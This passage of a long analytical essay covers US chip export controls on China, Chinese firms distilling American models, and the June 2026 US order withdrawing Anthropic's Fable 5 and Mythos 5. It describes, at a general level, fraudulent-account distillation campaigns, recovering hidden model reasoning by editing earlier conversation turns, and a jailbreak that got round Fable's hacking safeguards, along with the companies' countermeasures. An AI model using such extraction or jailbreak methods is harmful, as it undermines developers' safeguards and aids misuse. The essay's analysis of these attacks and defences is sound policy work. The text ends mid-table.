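The limit works out at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would have been well over it. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so no one knows yet how well it works. Its success depends largely on whether data centres can find out who really owns their customers. China's EUV project has used middlemen to hide who was buying parts, and a company that rents computing could do the same.

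### How much computing China has

The most candid account of the shortage comes from Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who spoke to investors for nearly four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it, and Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the whole text.

According to the transcript, Liang said America's advantage lay in computing rather than talent. He wanted 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a model as large as the leading ones, but Huawei could give him only 16,000, or 8% of that. Transformer puts Huawei's expected output for the whole year at 750,000, to be shared among all of China's AI companies. Liang's training run alone would use more than a quarter of that output. He expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "currently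 basically unsolvable".

He also said that it takes four Huawei 950s to match one Nvidia GB300. On that basis, Huawei's entire output would match fewer than 190,000 GB300s. But OKDIARIO points out that he didn't say which task he was comparing them on. He was also talking to people whose money he wanted, so he had a reason to stress that DeepSeek lacked chips rather than ability.

Estimates from outside China also suggest a big gap. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had tracked was in the United States and 15% was in China. But it had tracked only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and it counted machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia rented by Chinese companies would not count as Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated from Huawei's published plans that the company's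 chips would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate's author wanted to keep the controls, but Liang's figures imply a similar gap.

Forecasts of Huawei's output have been unreliable, though. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If it does make 750,000 in 2026, either his estimate was too low or its output will have nearly quadrupled in a year.

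Chinese companies can also get more out of the computing power they have. DeepSeek is known for efficient training methods, and others save computing power by training their models on answers from American models (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

### Do the controls buy time or help create a rival?

In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim accepts that the controls push China to make its own chips sooner, but he thinks the next few years matter most. He says OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. He argues that a temporary lead in computing power could become permanent if AI systems soon speed up AI research.

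Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chip and tool makers a home market they could not have won otherwise. ASML's finance chief said in October 2026 that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would push China to build its own tools (The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*). ASML would lose sales under tighter controls, but the British machine-makers of 1841 also had money at stake and were at least partly right. Liang reportedly agrees that American limits sped up work on alternatives. According to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, he said Nvidia was digging its own grave and that Huawei's best system was only about two years behind.

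Both sides could be right about the effects of the controls and still disagree about the policy. Suppose China would make all the chips it needs by 2040 without controls and by 2034 with them. The controls would leave China with less computing until 2034, but the United States would have less influence over China from then until 2040. Anyone who expects AI to become decisive by 2030 should therefore want the controls, but probably not someone who expects it to take until 2037.

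It's hard to tell by how many years the controls have brought forward China's self-sufficiency in chips. China's recruitment drive for chip engineers started in 2019, three years before the main controls, which suggests that China would have tried to become self-sufficient anyway. But the US had started pressing the Dutch to block EUV exports to China in 2018, and it blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so the drive might have been a response to those moves.

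Comparing types of chipmaking equipment would help show whether export controls speed up Chinese toolmakers, because the United States restricts some tools much more tightly than others. If controls do have this effect, Chinese firms' share of their home market should have grown fastest since 2022 in the tools that China can no longer buy abroad. Soha reports that bank analysts at Bernstein expect Chinese firms' share of China's market for all chipmaking equipment to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028, but a single figure for all tools can't show whether controls have this effect.

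When the United States allowed sales of the H20 to China again in 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy it. Critics of the controls would expect reversals like those over the H20 and H200 to send Chinese companies back to Nvidia, and Huawei to lose orders and invest less. The officials' response suggests they wanted self-sufficiency more than the chips, though three years of American controls may have convinced them to want it.

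It also matters whether Huawei has unsold chips. If it sells everything it can make, as Liang's account implies, then Nvidia chips sold to China mostly add to the country's computing power. If Huawei had chips it couldn't sell, Nvidia would be taking its customers, and the case for allowing Nvidia's sales would be stronger.

The chips used to train the best Chinese models may be the most important evidence. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Blackwells, China still needed American chips to get that close, and the controls failed mainly because they leaked. It would be much worse news for the controls' supporters if a Chinese company trained an equally good model entirely on Huawei chips. DeepSeek expects to receive Huawei's training chips as early as the end of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, so a first test of this could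 come within a year or so.

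## Copying AI models from their answers

A company that can't get enough chips can benefit from someone else's by training its own AI model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In 2026, American companies and officials accused many of China's leading AI developers of copying American models this way.

### What a customer can learn

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of the "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

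*L* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and training adds up the losses for every position in the text. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The student's loss is 0.60, using natural logarithms. Raising Canberra and lowering the other two to match the teacher's percentages would reduce the loss to its minimum of 0.38.

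An outside customer sees only the word the teacher picked, which is usually Canberra. His loss is then −log *q*(Canberra), or 0.51, and he learns nothing about how the teacher ranked Sydney and Melbourne. He could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question thousands of times, but he would have to pay for every answer. In practice he treats the teacher's text as if a very good human writer had produced it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, prefers to call this synthetic data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert explains that companies selling access to their models don't give customers the information needed for the original method.

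The most useful text for copying a model is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. A student model trained only on the answer to a hard maths problem has to infer the method. American companies therefore hide most of this reasoning, and distillers try to extract it.

A customer can also use the teacher model to grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A computer can check a maths answer or whether a program runs, but scoring an essay or a piece of legal advice takes judgement. A stronger model can do this cheaply if it has a list of criteria. It can also write tens of thousands of problems for the student to practise on.

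### What the answers cost

Anthropic's first accusations, in February 2026, involved about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens and the price was $20 per million tokens, the distillers got 32 billion tokens for about $640,000.

The true cost could be much higher. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would bring the total to between $3.2 million and $8 million at the same price. Customers also pay for the text they send in. But distillers buy flat-rate subscriptions in bulk and share them, which costs less than paying by the token.

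Even $8 million is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, which Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) puts at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of months of research. A distiller may also need far fewer answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into smaller models. At $20 per million tokens, they would cost $80,000.

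But the copier still needs chips and engineers to train a capable model that the answers can then improve. Lambert says researchers have often found that a particular model's answers unexpectedly make the model trained on them worse, and nobody can reliably predict when this will happen.

### The accusations

OpenAI and Microsoft began looking into distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI said in the letter, quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and had used other companies' services to hide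 where their requests came from. Google reported at about the same time that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it said three Chinese companies had got round this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by middlemen who resell access. One of the middlemen's networks had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

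In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added more companies and much bigger figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives those figures by company.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
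| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June–July |

Anthropic identified the companies mainly from internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. It says this data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot and let it trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing of the requests fitted MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

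Alibaba's accounts all used the same fixed instruction, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). At the peak, some 3,500 accounts sent almost three million requests a day, or about one request from each account every 100 seconds, day and night, which no human customer would do. Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. This would also have given the companies realistic questions to train on, and Lambert says good questions are often the hardest part of the data to get.

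Outsiders can't check most of this, because only Anthropic has the records. The company also competes with the firms it accuses, and it used its February report to argue for chip controls. Still, the reports are specific, and OpenAI and Google describe much the same behaviour. How much a campaign helps the copier also depends on its size. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make any real difference to its next model, though he wrote that before the July figure appeared.

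### What governments said

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation. It told officials to share information with American companies, help them work out defences and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. It imposed no penalties itself, and it accepted that distillation also has legitimate uses. The State Department then told American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. These details come from Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an article highly critical of the memorandum.

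The strongest official claims came on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the agency that helps protect American computer networks). The agencies named six companies, called distillation the "critical core" of their work, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also listed the American models that each company had allegedly copied.

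In November, a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In another paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Chinese government policies encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but do not direct companies to use American models.

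This evidence is easier to trust than the companies' accusations because the Chinese researchers published much of it themselves. It shows that distillation is common in China, but most of it concerns modest research projects and small models for industry, so it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models.

Chinese officials discussed distillation with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, they defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Moonshot has told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of design changes, not distillation.

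The Fudan article also accuses the Americans of double standards. American academics trained early open models on answers from OpenAI's models, and nobody called it theft. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor presented a new model as its own, until users noticed it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

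The Cursor case is slightly different because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. Breaking those restrictions is a breach of contract, but no court has clearly said whether it is also theft. The complaint about pirated books is harder to dismiss, though it doesn't change how much the Chinese companies copied.

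### Checking the advisory's dates

The agencies say DeepSeek copied 12 American models to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out later, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August).

DeepSeek kept updating both models, releasing a new R1 in May 2025 and several new versions of V3 during the year, so some of the later American models could have helped with the updates. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also on the list, came out on 29 September 2025. That was after the last version of R1 and after the period the advisory gives for the copying, which is in effect late 2024 to mid-2025.

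The dates matter for the advisory's claim about cost. It calls DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because the figure leaves out the value of the distilled data. That figure is for the first version of V3, for which DeepSeek could have used only the oldest models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. (DeepSeek's report did say that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research.)

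The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, shortly before K3 appeared in July. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. MiniMax's switch in February shows that a distiller can start collecting answers from a new model within a day, so Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's answers late in training. But Moonshot would have had little time to test them, and Anthropic says most of the customer questions that Moonshot passed on went to Opus, a different Claude model.

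One of the models on Moonshot's list, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use. The Chinese companies may still have distilled American models. The agencies may have merged several versions under one name and relied on company records that they couldn't publish. But their list is poor evidence of what went into any particular model.

### How much does distillation explain?

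An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main factor.

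A leading model is trained in roughly three stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token, using enormous amounts of text and computing. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good examples of the work its makers want. It then practises through reinforcement learning. Answers taken from another model are most useful as examples for fine-tuning, though some developers also add them late in pre-training.

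Lambert thinks copied answers help most when a company moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, where its model can't yet do anything useful. The company then does a great deal of reinforcement learning, for which its model has to produce its own attempts. He expects distillation to matter less as companies do more of this training. The analyst Ben Thompson had argued that distillation was becoming more important because companies were using it for reinforcement learning too. Lambert replied that having another model grade the attempts gives messy results, and that nobody could afford to use Fable for it on a large scale.

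Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar argument. He says the examples only give the student a start, and a company without them could pay human experts to write some. It could also have its model try each problem many times and keep the attempts that work. He points out that American companies pay people billions to write out their reasoning, so in his view they are distilling from humans. (Lambert and Millidge both work on models that use other models' answers, so they have reasons to defend the practice.)

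DeepSeek tested some of this directly in its experiments with R1. It trained one version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, and trained R1 on a few thousand worked examples before reinforcement learning. It also trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. The scores are from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME score |
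|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 71.0% |
| R1 | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | R1's answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | R1's answers | 28.9% |

R1-Zero supports Millidge's view because it is a strong model that learned to reason without anyone's examples. It scored only 15.6% before the reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek built it on V3, so if the agencies are right that V3 had also learned from American models, R1-Zero didn't start from scratch.

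The Qwen results show how much a weaker model can gain from training on a stronger model's answers. The larger Qwen scored nearly 26 points higher when trained on R1's answers than with reinforcement learning alone, and the training took less computing. It still didn't match R1, and the smallest Qwen fell far short. DeepSeek also owned R1, so it could use as much of the model's reasoning as it wanted, while outsiders distilling Anthropic's models have to work with whatever they can extract.

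Epoch AI estimated how much computing distillation saves. The savings were more than a hundredfold on the maths test it looked at, but only severalfold on a set of hard science questions. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of the method. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation can cut the computing a company needs severalfold, averaged over many kinds of task.

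Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made each of the two companies' chips as useful as three, that would help them a lot, but a tenfold gap would still be more than threefold. Epoch concludes that distillation narrows the gap without closing it.

Part of the gap would have closed anyway, because knowing that something is possible helps rivals. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small group of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months, using limited public information and without training on its answers.

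So the official claim that distillation is the main reason seems too strong, though it may have saved some companies months. The Shanghai researchers who had trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could eventually come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. The Soviet bloc's computer makers depended on IBM's in much the same way. But Lambert doesn't think a student model has to stay behind its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized model was once better than its largest one, partly because it had learned so well from it.

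### How far behind the copies are

Researchers usually measure the gap as the time a second group of models takes to match the leaders' scores. Published estimates differ partly because they compare different groups.

- **Chinese and American models:** about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security.
- **Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI:** about three months on average, in an estimate from October 2025 based on an index of many tests.
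- **Open-weight and closed models, UK AI Security Institute:** four to eight months, in a report from December 2025. The institute is the British government body that tests AI models.

Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, so the estimates partly cover the same models. In April 2026 Epoch found that neither gap had changed much over time. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

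All these figures may make the copies look better than they are. Lambert says Chinese companies train their models more for the standard tests, so the models do less well on other work. The figures also start from the day a model goes on sale, and American companies often use their models internally before that.

A lead of a few months is short compared with most earlier cases. Soviet copies of IBM's mainframes were seven or eight years behind, and even the Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one. The copy can also be valuable. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu extracted hacking skills from American models for its GLM-5.3. A US government testing centre then judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Anyone can download it, and it may not refuse requests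 that the American models would have refused.

### Making models harder to copy

Companies have four main kinds of defence, and all of them cause some trouble for honest customers.

Programs that detect copying look for accounts that are active around the clock, reach their limits on the first day or send thousands of near-identical requests. Anthropic says its detector wrongly flags less than 0.1% of cases, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that means 0.1% of requests, a business that sends 50,000 a day could have up to 50 blocked by mistake. Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to catch legitimate customers.

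**Identity checks.** A company can ask for better proof of who its customers are. Anthropic tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers often posed as them. Real students and start-ups now have to go through the extra checks too.

**Altered answers.** The agencies advise companies to give suspected distillers slightly different answers or quietly switch them to a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* adds that companies can put random noise into the answers, which makes them somewhat less accurate. In the 1980s, the CIA similarly let Soviet buyers have faulty chips. Distillers already test answers for signs of tampering, which takes time and money. But honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects also get worse answers, without knowing why. Safety researchers could also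 test the wrong model, so the agencies say companies should warn them.

**Hidden reasoning.** Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning so that customers can't read how it reached an answer. Distillers found that they could sometimes recover the reasoning by changing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic rejects requests with such changes on its newest models, according to its *Preserved thinking*. Some developers edited conversations for good reasons, such as to shorten long ones, and now have to rewrite their programs. Alternatively, they can have Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, but it may then use many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

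Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says that these methods cut the data that distillers collect by about 90–99%. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and it excludes any distillation that the company fails to recognise. Anthropic bans persistent offenders and charges for some requests even when it blocks them. It says it has turned away a lot of revenue as a result. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar defences, because otherwise distillers will move to a less protected model.

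Defences against distillation may already be slowing at least one company. Zhipu planned to release its next big model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Zhipu released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models around three or four times its size.

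If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, cutting it by 90% or more should have a visible effect within a year. But the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect only five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so it will be hard to tell whether a delay came from the rule or from the cut in distillation. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects the loss of distilled data to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of computing to hold up the large new ones. A string of late updates in early 2027 would therefore point to the loss of distilled data. Chan also expects the gap with American models to widen for a while.

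A company could also refuse to sell direct access to its best model and let customers use it only through the company's products. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling direct access soon, because so many customers build their own software on it. Keeping the model for internal use only would stop distillation completely, but the company would then earn nothing from customers on that model to help pay for the next one.

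## The June 2026 US export order on two AI models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models from sale, one of them for almost three weeks. The order concerned who could use the models. Nobody had stolen the weights, so this is a case about controlling access rather than preventing theft.

### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defending computer systems.

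Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials on Thursday evening and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models but would not describe the threat.

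The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a Commerce Department licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

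On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let approved US organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but kept the controls on Fable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

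The letter gave no reason for the order. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much milder jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the flaws Fable found were minor and already known. The statement also argues that recalling a model over such a jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no company could promise that its model would never be jailbroken.

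Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do this too. Anthropic ran these tests itself and clearly wanted this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

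Officials may have had another reason for the order. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source claim that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. That fear would explain an export order better than the jailbreak does, since American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones.

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised to:

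- give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a common security standard for the industry.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with clear standards and a fair process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also complains that the government has no standard way to assess such risks and no proportionate remedies.

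### How using a model became an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The head of the department's export bureau told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

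The legal argument seems to have three steps:

1. American export law covers "technology", meaning information that people need to develop, produce or use something.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to his home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. (It doesn't apply to permanent residents.)
3. Letting a foreigner use an AI model releases the model to him.

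The third step is the weakest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. The House had also passed its bill on remote access in January because members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

The government could reply that distillation lets users extract what a model can do, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

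The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether it was legal.

A control on the weights alone would have been much easier to defend. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review. Such a control would have affected only some of Anthropic's foreign staff, however, because customers never receive the weights. The November rule on rented computing avoids the problem by controlling the chips in the data centre, which are clearly goods.

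### What it denied to rivals, and what it cost

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China. The order would have cut off Chinese distillers who were using Fable through false accounts, but they could still use Claude Opus.

A British and American government assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July, suggests what the order could keep from rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20 on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and the best closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. Rivals therefore had good reason to want the full abilities of a model like Mythos. But if Anthropic's tests are right, they already had the abilities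 described in Amazon's report, because anyone could use Kimi K2.7.

The order disrupted customers immediately. Some businesses that had built Fable into their daily work had to stop in the middle of a task. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find every program, including automatic ones, that sent requests to either model, and to check whether any foreign employee or contractor could reach the models indirectly.

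Rozenshtein points out that the order could also bar some of the people Anthropic needs to fix the jailbreak, and that a lasting ban would make it very hard for American AI companies to hire foreign talent. The Manhattan Project faced a similar problem with its physicists.

Lutnick solved this by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff. For the last four days of the order, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos, while a bank in Paris could not use Fable. If the aim was to contain the technology, the foreign staff were a greater risk than foreign customers, because some of them may know how to build another such model.

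### Different access for different users

Project Glasswing offers a less drastic way to control access. Anthropic gives access to a model's hacking skills to a few chosen organisations that need them for defence, and gives everyone else the same model with filters. When a filter blocks a request to Fable, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be a long way from anything dangerous.

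OpenAI has done much the same. In June it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. It said this should be only a short-term step. In September it began selling GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities.

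Checking a few hundred organisations is much easier than checking the nationality of millions of users, and most customers keep most of what they paid for. Someone trying to distill the model would also find it harder to pose as a power company than as a student. But each jailbreak gives an ordinary user some of the capability meant only for trusted partners. And a thief could steal either version to the same effect, because both have the same weights.

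Companies might not get to choose the partners. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the order called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

### How allies responded

The order made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Reuters, says that diplomats had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for the G7, the group of large rich democracies.

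Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He has a point, since Americans lost access too. But a hospital in Lyon that depends on a model is harmed by losing access to it, whatever Washington's motive was.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and even after that it could deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, though Europe had been a US ally for decades.

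Leading AI models are harder to duplicate because their cost grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year. A country that can barely afford to match the leaders today would need 4 to 12 times as much money to match them in two years. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries to negotiate guaranteed access, pool resources with their neighbours and run open-weight models on their own computers.

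Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI, much as Italian mill owners turned to Belgium for machinery. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded. But China could stop publishing new ones, and the best need a lot of hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 AI chips.

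### When withholding slows defenders more than attackers

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whom a developer slows down by keeping an AI model to itself. The paper considers three groups: sophisticated attackers such as states, opportunists who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software.

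If the developer withholds its model, the sophisticated attackers and the defenders each look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distill the model or wait for a competitor's. Commey assumes that each group has a constant rate of success, λ, so its chance of having a substitute within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*). If a group has several independent routes, its λ is the sum of their rates.

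Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once. It therefore helps a group only to the extent that the group would still have been without a substitute. If *q* is how useful the model is to the group, the gain at time *t* is

*q* × *e*^(−λ*t*)

The table shows the gain after one year in three cases. The first uses Commey's illustrative rates and assumes the model is equally useful to both groups.

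| Case | Attackers | Defenders | Gain to attackers | Gain to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
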